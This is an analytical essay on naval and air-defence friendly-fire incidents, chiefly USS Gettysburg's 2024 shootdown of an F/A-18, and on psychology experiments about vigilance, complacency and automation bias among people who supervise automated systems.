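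The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones that night, an official said in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, and there were reports of more drones in the air. The cruiser's crew had been fighting shortly before the two jets approached, and Business Insider reported that there seemed to be some confusion about whether the attack was over.

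The first jet, which was working as a tanker, was coming in to land. Its two crew members saw the missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was aimed at a drone. Then it turned towards them, and they ejected. The crew of the second jet, which had taken fuel from the first shortly before, saw the explosion and then a second launch. They accelerated and got ready to eject, but the missile's motor burned out and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

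### How a tanker became a cruise missile

Gettysburg's crew had several ways to recognise a friendly jet, and each had failed or become less reliable by the time the jets returned.

| Source of identity | What it should have provided | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Link 16 | Each jet's own report of its position and identity | Regular outages for weeks, including about three hours that evening |
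| Identification friend or foe (IFF) | A coded reply from the jet's transponder | Intermittent faults that the watch did not know about |
| The cruiser's main radar | An unbroken track of each jet | Less coverage while the helicopter landed |
| E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft | A separate view from above | Trouble with its radar |
| The flight plan | A list of who was in the air and when they would return | The defence plan did not reach every unit, and later changes surprised the captain |
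| Voice radio | Confirmation of who had landed | Some messages went unacknowledged |

The IFF faults were especially confusing because the equipment kept working in part. The investigation, as quoted by TWZ, lists old replies staying on the display, encrypted replies failing to appear, and replies not matching the tracks from Cooperative Engagement Capability, the system through which ships share radar measurements. An operator who sees correct replies from some aircraft has little reason to suspect that replies from others are missing from the screen.

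According to TWZ, sailors told investigators that the IFF had failed often, but the people on watch that night did not know it was not working. Nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that both IFF and Link 16 were working.

The reduced radar coverage may have made this worse. Ships limit their radar while a helicopter lands because a powerful beam can endanger the aircraft and people on deck. If the radar loses a friendly jet for a few minutes, the jet can reappear as a new track without its earlier identification, and the crew must identify it again. The public accounts do not say whether this happened to either F/A-18, only that the crew labelled both "unknown" instead of "friendly".

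The Hawkeye early-warning aircraft should have been the best safeguard against such gaps, because its radar can follow from above an aircraft the ship has lost. But its radar was having problems and Link 16 was unreliable, so it could not be counted on to correct the cruiser's picture. The faults had different causes, so this was not a simple dependent failure. Still, the safeguards were less separate than they looked, because the Hawkeye and the jets' own position reports both relied on Link 16.

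The jets' speed might still have been a clue. An F/A-18 close to landing flies at roughly 140 knots, while a subsonic cruise missile flies at 500 knots or more. If the tanker had already slowed down, its speed should have cast doubt on the label, although a slow drone could also have been flying at that speed. The published accounts don't give the speed shown on the cruiser's displays, so the jet may still have been flying much faster when the crew identified it.

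### The belief that everyone had landed

Observers on Gettysburg thought that the carrier had recovered all its aircraft. The Hawkeye was still overhead, but the mistake was reasonable for a crew that had missed some of the messages about landings. It probably did more harm than any single equipment fault, because it ruled out the ordinary explanation for an unidentified object approaching the carrier, which is that it was a returning aircraft.

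A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two false beliefs combined. Suppose a missile never answers an IFF query and a friendly jet fails to answer 1 time in 50 when the equipment works. The absence of a reply then multiplies the odds that the object is a missile by 50. If the equipment is faulty and half of all friendly jets seem not to answer, the absence of a reply multiplies the odds by only 2. If no replies get through, the odds stay the same.

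| What the officer knows about IFF | Chance of a missile if 1 unidentified object in 5 is one | Chance if the officer thinks 19 in 20 are |
|---|---|---|
| It works | 93% | 99.9% |
| It misses half of friendly replies | 33% | 97% |
| It is dead | 20% | 95% |

In the first column, knowing about the fault changes the decision. With jets still in the air, an officer who knew that half of them might appear silent would have good reason to wait or ask. That knowledge hardly matters in the second column, because an officer who thinks that nearly every friendly aircraft has landed will treat the object as a missile unless an IFF reply appears.

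The watch therefore needed both a warning that IFF was unreliable and an accurate list of the aircraft still flying, which the carrier could have given them by radio. Repairing the IFF would have helped with or without that list, because a correct friendly reply is strong evidence even to someone who thinks no friendly aircraft are flying.

### Almost five minutes without a cease-fire

Air Force Times reports that the lawyer on the strike group's staff saw the friendly symbols at 23:25, the same minute as the first missile launch. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for a possible attack on its own side. Yet almost five minutes passed before the watch captain directed the cruiser to hold fire, break off the engagement or cease fire.

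Most of that delay made no difference to the two jets, because the cruiser fired the second missile within about a minute of the first. To prevent the second launch, someone would have had to notice the error, believe it, and get an order to the cruiser's operations room within that minute. A slightly later order might still have helped, since an Aegis crew can destroy one of its missiles in flight. The remaining minutes mattered for the third aircraft, which the crew had targeted and might have fired at.

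According to TWZ, people called for a cease-fire, but the crew ignored the calls or did not hear them. This is compatible with the finding that the watch captain gave no order, because pilots or others may have made the calls over the radio. In that case, the crew had a warning it could have acted on without waiting for a superior.

Investigators thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. That is a demanding standard, because he had about a minute. The staff are easier to fault for having no faster way to relay a warning from the person who saw the friendly symbols to the people firing the missiles. A rule letting anyone in the strike group call an immediate halt would save time, but a mistaken halt during a missile attack could leave the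 carrier undefended for several seconds.

### What the investigators blamed

People decided to fire both missiles. No published account suggests that Aegis launched them by itself, and investigators consistently treated the shots as the decision of the captain, Justin Hodges. An extra approval step would have helped little, because the people asked to approve the shot already believed the target was a missile.

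The investigators judged the captain's decision wrong given all the information available to him. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) and Task & Purpose both quote the report as calling the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". TWZ has "responsible" instead of "reasonable". "Reasonable" is probably correct, because two outlets agree on it and "reasonable and prudent" is a common legal standard.

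The investigators wrote that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team in the operations room could not help him regain it. They also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. According to Breaking Defense, the crew also relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

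That last finding looks like an unusual form of automation bias. The crew seem to have trusted the absence of a friendly signal, rather than accepting a wrong recommendation from the computer. Their error also differed from the one on USS Vincennes, where the crew misread correct data. On Gettysburg the data was incomplete, and the display did not reliably show what was missing.

How much blame the captain deserves depends on what he could have known. In his defence, he had been fighting real missiles, his crew believed the jets had landed, and the equipment that should have corrected that belief was faulty. He also told investigators that the reassignment of strike jets to air defence had surprised him, and he had called his superiors to raise his concern. But the call also counts against him, because it shows he knew the flying plan had changed and so had reason to check who was still in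 the air before firing at something near the carrier.

The investigators found that the captain had been able to understand and reduce both the equipment faults and the crew's weak skills. They had the full record when they judged him, and "all the information available" included facts held by different people in different rooms, which he could use only if they reached him. Still, it was his job to know that his ship's IFF was unreliable, and the faults had recurred for weeks, which gave him time to learn it.

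The Navy removed Hodges from command about a month after the shootdown and has not disclosed any other punishments. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation as fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group from faulty equipment and poor preparation.

### Training and fatigue

The cruiser and the carrier had spent little time working together. Gettysburg had been with the strike group for only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and had rejoined the carrier in the Red Sea three or four days before it. Over the whole deployment, the two ships had spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart. An official from the strike group complained that the joint training had been a list of tasks to complete, with no chance to find out what didn't work and try again.

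This may explain some of the mistakes better than individual carelessness does. A crew that has worked often with the same pilots learns their normal routes home and usual landing order, much as Michael Riley on HMS Gloucester had learned the pattern of returning American bombers. Gettysburg's crew had few chances to learn the habits of Truman's air wing. They also took no part in planning that night's strike, even though they would have to protect the returning aircraft.

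The strike group had nevertheless passed its pre-deployment checks. According to the investigators, its sailors had trained and been certified in forceful backup, but did not use it when they needed to. A Navy official told reporters that commanders certify only units that have the people, training and equipment for their mission. The shootdown suggests that certification is weak evidence of how a team will behave in the middle of the night, after a real attack, with faults that its exercises did not include.

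Fatigue may also have contributed. The investigators wrote that "physiological and psychological factors" could have reduced the watch's ability to understand what was happening. The first launch came at 02:25, after many hours of operations. But the public accounts do not include how long the people on watch had been awake or how much they had slept, so fatigue cannot be separated from the other causes.

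The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reported that Navy officials said all four of the deployment's accidents were preventable despite the pressure of combat. That is almost certainly true of the Gettysburg shootdown, because an accurate list of landings or one working IFF reply might have prevented it. But another crew could still make a similar error, because so many things had gone wrong on Gettysburg that commanders could fix several of them and still leave a ship vulnerable to a different combination of failures.

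### Fifty-five million dollars of corrections

After the shootdown, the Navy found that the problem with the link between IFF and the rest of the combat system also affected ships other than Gettysburg, including some that were not cruisers. Officials told TWZ that the problem existed "across the board" and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting this and other faults in Aegis software. Business Insider put the price of the lost fighter at roughly $60 million.

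Other ships with the same fault had defended themselves for more than a year without shooting down an American aircraft. Their crews may have known about the problem and worked around it, had enough other information to identify friendly jets, or been lucky. Their clean record did not show that their IFF was sound, just as the fact that Patriot had not missed a Scud before 25 February 1991 did not show that its clock was accurate.

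The Navy also started 15 training initiatives, led by the centre that teaches its surface crews to fight. It has set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to incorporate lessons from accidents into future training. The investigators recommended sending their report to dozens of units and commands, but the public version leaves out many of the conclusions. The two aircrews were already frustrated by what they saw as a lack of action, and accounts of the incident reached social media months before the official release.

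Neither software repairs nor training will guarantee that a crew knows when its equipment has failed. It would help if the display showed, beside each aircraft's identity, whether the IFF and data link were working. An officer could then distinguish an aircraft that did not reply from one whose reply the ship could not receive. The published accounts do not say whether the corrections include such a feature, or how many aircraft other crews had mislabelled before someone noticed. That number would be the best measure of how often the fault created danger.

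Ten months earlier, in February 2024, the German frigate Hessen had made a similar mistake when it fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Red Sea. A technical fault in the ship's radar system kept the missiles from reaching the drone, according to Business Insider. By common accounts, the crew had seen no friendly IFF reply and had asked allied forces whether the drone was theirs, but nobody had claimed it. Gettysburg's crew should have asked other units too, but asking helps only if the question reaches the right unit. Because the drone survived, a count of aircraft lost would miss this error.

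### Drones that nobody stopped

Returning friendly aircraft can also hide a real attack. On 28 January 2024, two days before Gravely's interception, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan near the Syrian border. It reportedly killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40. Officials said soon afterwards that an American drone had been returning to the base at about the same time, and that the defenders might have mistaken the attacking drone for it. Other early assessments suggested that the attacking drone had flown too low for the base's sensors to detect.

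These explanations point to different remedies. If the defenders saw the drone but thought it was friendly, then misinformed supervisors held their fire, the reverse of what happened on Gettysburg, and better identification might have helped. If they never detected it, the base needed a sensor that could detect drones at lower altitudes. The first explanation is plausible because the two drones could have looked alike on radar, but the public evidence does not establish it.

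If that account is right, Tower 22 and Gettysburg show why telling defenders to be more careful would not solve the problem. Defenders who hesitate to fire on objects on a friendly return route are less likely to shoot down their own pilots but more likely to let an attacking drone through. Only better information about which objects are friendly and which are hostile can reduce both errors at once.

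Defenders in Kuwait had no chance to make that judgement on 1 March 2026, when an Iranian drone hit Port Shuaiba and killed six American soldiers during the war between the United States and Iran. Radar and other defences did not detect the drone, and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), which relays an Associated Press report. The Army's investigation concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties. It did not blame anyone or recommend discipline, as ABC News' *Army investigation into deadly Kuwait attack stops short of assigning blame* (2026) also reported.

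A survivor, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, has asked Congress for an independent investigation. The Army's report is nearly 400 pages long but heavily redacted, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, so outsiders cannot easily check its conclusion. If the drone went undetected, the people on watch had nothing to approve or veto, as at Dhahran in 1991. But that would not show whether commanders had given the port adequate sensors and shelter before the attack.

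### Who shot down the F-15s over Kuwait?

The next morning, three American F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait in the same war. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) gives the time as 11:03 p.m. US Eastern time on 1 March, or 7:03 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait. It says that "Kuwaiti air defenses" shot the jets down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

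That phrase suggests missiles fired from the ground, perhaps Patriots, which Kuwait operates. Other evidence points to a pilot. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, people familiar with the matter said at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was believed to be responsible. Central Command declined to comment on the claim while the investigation continued. The two accounts may not conflict, because a country's air defences can include its fighters.

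TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* notes that an attack by another aircraft would help explain why everyone survived, since missiles carried by fighters usually have smaller warheads. Their survival is only weak evidence of such an attack, because the crew that Gettysburg shot down also survived a much larger missile by ejecting before it hit. The article also relays a claim that one of the drones entering Kuwait at the time killed the six Americans, but the Army's report dates that strike to the day before.

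Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported in September that the Congressional Research Service, which provides research to the US Congress, listed all three F-15Es as losses to friendly fire. This latest official count does not include who shot them down. Valduga added that experts who examined images thought an F/A-18 had fired the missile that hit at least one of the jets. It was still not fully clear from the public evidence how the jets were misidentified.

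The better-supported explanation is currently that a crewed Kuwaiti fighter shot down the three F-15s, although this rests mainly on unnamed sources and outside analysis. If so, the losses would not be evidence of how reliably an automated battery chooses its targets. They would still be relevant to how well people catch identification errors, because a pilot can sometimes see an aircraft directly, yet all three were shot down. The pilot may have been too far away to see the jets, or may have followed a controller whose display already showed them as hostile. If the display mislabelled them, the case would be much more like the Gettysburg case and Patriot's errors in 2003, whichever weapon was used.

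## Experiments on people who supervise automation

In the attacks and accidents since 1982, faulty equipment, false beliefs, poor training and sometimes fatigue occurred together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. In experiments, psychologists can vary one of these factors at a time. They have tested how long people can watch for rare signals, how well people notice a failing machine while doing other work, and how often they follow wrong advice. The results are stronger evidence about what impairs supervision than about how often a real crew would fail.

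### How detection falls during a watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed German submarines more often the longer they had been on watch, although they were well trained and highly motivated. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a book chapter about tank crews and similar teams, the Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised the Clock Test.

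Participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one step a second, and reported each time it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every 100 movements, as Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Some people watched for one or two hours without a break, while others watched for two half-hours with a half-hour's rest between them.

Detection fell after the first half-hour and stayed low until a rest restored it fully. Shalev calls this vigilance decrement drastic, while *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts it at about 10 per cent after 30 minutes, followed by a slower decline. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes.

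Mackworth also told some participants in advance that a second display would show an aircraft entering a danger zone after an hour, and that they should expect more signals then. This had no effect. Others waited for a telephone call, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made their detection worse overall, but it improved sharply once the call came. The improvement may have come more from the interruption than the encouragement, since Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that simply urging people to pay attention did not help.

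A fall in detection can have two causes. Watchers may become worse at distinguishing a signal from the background, or they may distinguish it as well as before but want stronger evidence before reporting it. Signal detection theory, a statistical model of such decisions, separates the two by also counting false alarms. It measures a person's sensitivity as

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

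where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. The table uses invented rates.

| Stage of the watch | Signals detected | False alarms per 1,000 non-signals | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 84% | 23 | 3.0 |
| Later, if the person wants stronger evidence | 69% | 6 | 3.0 |
| Later, if the person perceives less well | 69% | 23 | 2.5 |

The last two people miss the same number of signals but need different help. The one who is more cautious about reporting might improve if commanders made clear they would tolerate false alarms, while the other needs a rest or a clearer display. People can also become more cautious about reporting without being tired, as the officers on HMS Sheffield may have done after days of false reports.

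Psychologists still disagree about whether people miss more signals the longer they watch mainly because they become more cautious about reporting them or because they become less sensitive to them. Early experiments mostly pointed to greater caution. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions, most of which showed some loss of sensitivity. Critics replied that many tests produce hardly any false alarms, so greater caution can look like lost sensitivity. Some recent data fit a third explanation, that watchers briefly stop paying attention. Klein and Feltmate accept that some of the measured loss of sensitivity is an artefact, but they think it would be wrong to dismiss all of it.

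The Clock Test resembles some air-defence tasks more than others. Klein and Feltmate cite the psychologist Donald Broadbent's conclusion that detection does not decline when the signal lasts. A track usually stays on the screen, so the vigilance decrement does not explain well why USS Stark's watch did not notice for about two minutes that an aircraft had turned towards the ship. The test is a better model for detecting a short burst from an attacker's radar, which a receiver operator can miss by looking away.

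Real attacks are far rarer than Mackworth's signals, which came at 36 an hour. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect a smaller share of signals as signals become less frequent, so a crew that waits months for an attack is probably more likely to miss it than the laboratory results suggest.

### Failures missed during other work

Most supervisors of air-defence weapons have more than one thing to watch. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people notice an automated system's failures while doing other tasks. By common accounts, 24 people without pilot training used a simple flight simulator, where they steered, managed fuel and watched engine gauges. Automation corrected most gauge faults, and the participants had to catch the ones it missed.

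The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures. By common accounts, they detected about a third of them, compared with about four-fifths for participants whose automation varied. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and reliability made no difference.

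The researchers called the effect complacency. In this experiment, it appeared only when people had other work to do and the automation behaved consistently, so boredom does not explain it. Good detection in the monitoring-only test does not refute Mackworth, because a gauge fault may be easier to see than a skipped step. But it does show that a person who monitors a display adequately on its own can monitor it poorly when it competes with other displays.

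"Complacency" may be too harsh a word. A person with three tasks has to look away from two of them, and it is reasonable to choose the two that seem to need the least attention. To establish complacency, researchers would need to show that the person checked less often than the risk of failure justified. An officer who habitually looks away from whatever seems to need the least attention may miss a rare but disastrous failure, even if the habit works well for everything else on the console.

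*Humans and Automation*, a review of how people use and misuse automation, uses the term "disuse" for people neglecting an automated aid, often because it has given false alarms. An operator on USS Stark had switched off a missile alarm for much the same reason. According to the review, designers often set alarms without considering how rare the real danger is.

### How wrong advice changes a targeting decision

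A supervisor who is paying attention may still accept a wrong recommendation, which researchers call a commission error. An omission error is a failure to act because the automation gave no prompt. Both are forms of automation bias.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied the effects of wrong advice in a simulated command post. By common accounts, 18 participants chose which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. They worked by hand or with one of four aids. One aid only organised the relevant information, while the other three recommended decisions in varying detail. The aids were right 60 or 80 per cent of the time.

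People decided faster with a correct decision aid than by hand, but less accurately when the aid was wrong. Wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrongly organised information did when the aid was more reliable overall, while both reduced accuracy when it was less reliable. The researchers concluded that users should be able to inspect the underlying data if a decision aid cannot be fully reliable.

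This result supports the display changes the Navy considered after the Vincennes shootdown. It does not show that more data will always help, because inspecting the data takes time. The aids in the experiment were wrong at least one time in five, far more often than a navy would tolerate in a weapon. The experiment also had only 18 participants, too few for a precise estimate.

Imperfect automation affects professionals too. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, tested air traffic controllers on spotting aircraft on conflicting paths. With reliable automation, the controllers detected conflicts better and sooner than they did by hand. With imperfect automation, their performance fell significantly. They tended to do slightly worse when the aid missed conflicts than when it gave false alarms, but this trend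 was too weak to support a general rule.

The two kinds of error may have different effects when an aid fails for the first time. In Wickens, Clegg and colleagues' *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, people used an aid that worked several times before it either gave wrong advice or gave none. By common accounts, wrong advice reduced accuracy much more, while missing advice mainly slowed people down. In that task, however, people knew there was a problem to solve. The Patriot crew at Dhahran in 1991 may have had only the system's track to alert them to an incoming Scud, and the system failed to produce one.

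### Friend or enemy? The nine-country experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final journal version 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They practised five times with feedback, then classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

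After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their response. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an artificial intelligence (AI) algorithm or a human analyst, whether that source had completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it, and whether the recommendation was right. In a control condition, participants received no recommendation and their first answer was final.

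People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the trials with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their background in AI, a measure that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they come to understand its limits as they learn more.

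These results are good evidence that experience affects how readily people take advice, but weaker evidence about automation bias, because the main measure counted any change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, which are a good use of advice. There is also little data at the top of the scale, since only 25 participants answered both questions in the AI knowledge quiz correctly. In an additional analysis, among people who had done poorly in practice, those with more AI background used the AI's advice more accurately, with accuracy rising from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent. This supports the theory more directly, but only for some of the participants.

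In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier trials, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

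| Measure | West Point cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer after AI advice, as a share of all easier AI trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated rate when the AI's advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Coded as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all easier AI trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the best measure of how often wrong advice misled people, because about half of the recommendations were correct. Wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. If the practice scores held in the main trials, it overturned about one in ten of the cadets' correct answers and one in three of the civilians'. But the civilians' practice score was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to follow a trained adviser, so some of what the researchers counted as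 bias may have been sensible.

The count in the last row probably includes trials in which the advice matched the person's first answer, so there was nothing to change. Otherwise, because only about half of the trials had correct advice, the figures would mean that both groups rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. The row is therefore weak evidence about algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

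The cadets' advantage is encouraging, but the experiment cannot show that military education caused it. All the cadets were volunteers from one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before AI tools became so common. AI background did not significantly predict errors in the new analysis. Kahn and colleagues report different overall rates of changing answers in their tables and text, but the cadets' rate is lower in both. They did not test omission errors, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

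Civilians and cadets both treated human and AI advice much alike. The civilians changed their answer after 12.1 per cent of AI recommendations and 11.1 per cent of human ones, and the cadets after 6.5 and 6.1 per cent. Much of what looks like automation bias in this task may therefore be a general readiness to accept advice. That fits the Vincennes case, in which officers accepted a colleague's false report that an airliner was descending. Aegis could not recognise an aircraft's type, although Kahn and colleagues, who cite the case as algorithm aversion, say that it had identified the aircraft as civilian.

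### Boredom, competing tasks and too many threats

These experiments separate three problems that accounts of combat often combine under "workload" or "inattention".

| Problem | What happens | Best evidence | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long, quiet watch | People miss brief signals | Mackworth's Clock Test | Rest, interruptions, feedback |
| Competing tasks | People check reliable automation too little | Parasuraman and colleagues, 1993 | Fewer other duties, a reason to check |
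| Too many threats at once | There is not enough time to judge each one | Experiments with many missiles or displays | Fewer decisions per person, more automation |

Researchers measure how detection changes over a long watch. A decline could come from boredom, mental fatigue or a growing belief that no signal will appear. Rest helps with boredom and fatigue, but may do little for a crew that has good reason to believe nobody will attack.

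Even a fully attentive supervisor will fall behind if threats appear faster than one person can identify them. If each identification takes 10 seconds, one person can complete six in a minute. If eight objects appear in that minute, two will still be unidentified at the end.

Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested how well operators could redirect different numbers of simulated Tomahawk missiles in flight. Reportedly, they managed 12 missiles about as well as eight, but did significantly worse with 16. The missiles were attacking targets, not defending a ship, so the result does not establish 12 as a safe limit for an air-defence crew. But performance can hold steady as the load rises and then drop, so an exercise with a moderate number of threats could make a crew look more capable than it would be in a large raid.

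Experiments with several displays show that people can perform steadily but poorly. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who watched three displays in one study got worse from the first signal. In other studies, with six to 36 sources, detection hardly declined over several hours, but people missed many signals throughout. A commander who looked only for a decline during the watch would not have noticed this problem.

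Time pressure and difficulty also make people more willing to take advice. In the nine-country experiment, participants changed their answer after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder trials, which had less visible detail. This may have been sensible, because they had less evidence of their own, but it means that a hurried supervisor checks the computer less effectively when identification is hardest.

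### What has reduced the errors

Breaks are the simplest remedy for the decline in detection during a long watch, and they have some of the best support. Klein and Feltmate describe experiments in which rest, interruptions or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline. In one, participants who had a 30-second interruption every five minutes maintained their detection much better than those who had none. Feedback is harder to provide at sea because, on a watch with no attacks, the crew's detection can't be assessed unless the navy inserts test signals.

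Training can also expose people to more signals than they will meet on duty. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who had trained with frequent signals later detected more of them, both when signals were frequent and when they were rare. The benefit might fade over a long deployment.

Varying the automation's reliability reduced complacency in the 1993 experiment, but a navy would not deliberately make a weapon less reliable. A practical alternative is to give a task back to the person from time to time. By common accounts, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that people who had controlled a task by hand for ten minutes were better at noticing automation failures once the task was automated again. An air-defence crew could do identification by hand during a quiet watch, but should not be doing so when a missile arrives.

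Another approach is to expose people to automation failures during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 participants who used an automated diagnostic aid in a simulated process plant. By common accounts, people who had experienced the aid's failures in training checked its advice more thoroughly, but were still at risk of following a wrong diagnosis. Hawley's findings on Patriot crews trained after 2003 are consistent with these results.

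By common accounts, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that training that warned about automation bias reduced commission errors in a flight simulator but not omission errors. Adding a second crew member did not reduce either type of error, nor did prompts to verify the automation's directions. The result for second crew members is another reason for caution about putting a second person at the same console.

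Showing supervisors an aid's confidence can help if the display is informative. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) is commonly reported to have found that pilots who saw a continuously updated display of an icing aid's confidence had fewer stalls than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability, and were more likely to reverse a response that was not working.

The West Point experiment shows how a confidence label can mislead. The cadets changed their answers after 8.5 per cent of recommendations from a source described as extensively tested, and after 4.6 per cent of those from one described as still being tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded reasonably to the descriptions, but the researchers had randomly assigned correct and incorrect advice to both kinds of source, so the label was no guide to whether the advice was right. A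 real display could cause the same error if it kept showing high confidence after a sensor had failed, much as USS Gettysburg's crew kept trusting an identification system that was losing replies.

### Can students stand in for a crew in danger?

Crews differ from most experimental participants in skill, motivation and the danger they face. Skill matters, since the cadets were better than the civilians at identifying aircraft and resisting wrong advice, but it does not remove the effects. The air traffic controllers did worse with imperfect automation, and Mackworth's research began because trained radar operators were missing submarines on real patrols. Field and laboratory evidence agree on the direction of these effects.

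The size of the effects is much less certain. The AI in the aircraft experiment was wrong about half the time, whereas an operational system might be wrong once in thousands of tracks. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. A crew that has seen months of correct identifications may therefore be more likely than the cadets to accept a wrong one. But a crew can also ask other ships, look at several sensors and discuss a doubtful track, which the cadets could not do.

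Short sessions leave out much of what shapes a crew's trust. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the flight-simulator sessions reportedly lasted half an hour each. Participants had no time to form the habits of a long deployment, become exhausted, or learn which colleague's reports to doubt. They also knew researchers were testing them, which probably made them more attentive than a crew on its hundredth uneventful night.

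Experimenters cannot ethically make people fear being hit, and the cadets' reward was a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of their course points. Danger might make some people check more carefully and others seize on the first explanation, and the Navy's simulator research after Vincennes did not settle this question. Planners therefore cannot use the cadets' 8.3 per cent as the error rate for an operations room. To estimate that rate, a navy could include rare false labels in unannounced drills on its own ships and count how many the crews catch.

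## How much a human check adds: the arithmetic

The number of friendly aircraft an air-defence system will fire at depends partly on how often the crew misses false labels, and partly on whether the crew tends to miss the same tracks that the automation gets wrong. Even a reliable figure for the crew's miss rate would therefore not be enough to predict it. Engineers have formulas for this overlap in errors, mostly from nuclear power, and invented numbers can show what they would mean for air defence.

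### When to multiply two error rates

Suppose the automation wrongly marks 1 friendly track in 100 as hostile, and an attentive supervisor in veto mode misses 1 such error in 10. Neither figure comes from a real system. Multiplying them gives 1 mistaken shot per 1,000 friendly tracks, so the supervisor seems to prevent nine out of ten mistaken shots.

The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, meaning that the supervisor is no more likely to miss an error on the tracks that confuse the automation than on any others. The rule that always holds is:

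P(both fail) = P(automation fails) × P(supervisor fails, given that the automation has failed)

The last term can be much larger than the supervisor's average miss rate. The table shows how this could happen with 10,000 friendly aircraft if a silent transponder makes an aircraft harder for both the computer and the supervisor to identify.

| Friendly aircraft | Number | Wrongly marked hostile | Supervisor's miss rate | Errors that get through |
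|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transponder answers | 9,000 | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Transponder silent | 1,000 | 90 | 55% | 49.5 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 10% on average | 50 |

The automation still mislabels 1 friendly aircraft in 100, and the supervisor would still miss 1 false label in 10 if all 10,000 aircraft were mislabelled. But 5 errors per 1,000 friendly aircraft get through instead of 1, because most of the false labels are on aircraft that the supervisor also finds difficult.

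### The handbook formulas

Analysts rarely know enough to fill in such a table. The *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (Swain and Guttmann, Sandia National Laboratories, 1983) gives a shortcut. The analyst assigns a pair of tasks one of five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance of failing the second task after failing the first. In the table, N is the supervisor's basic miss rate, which would apply if the failures were independent.

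| Dependence | Miss rate after an automation error | If N = 0.1 | Friendly tracks fired at, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.1 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 1.45 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.229 | 2.29 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 10 |

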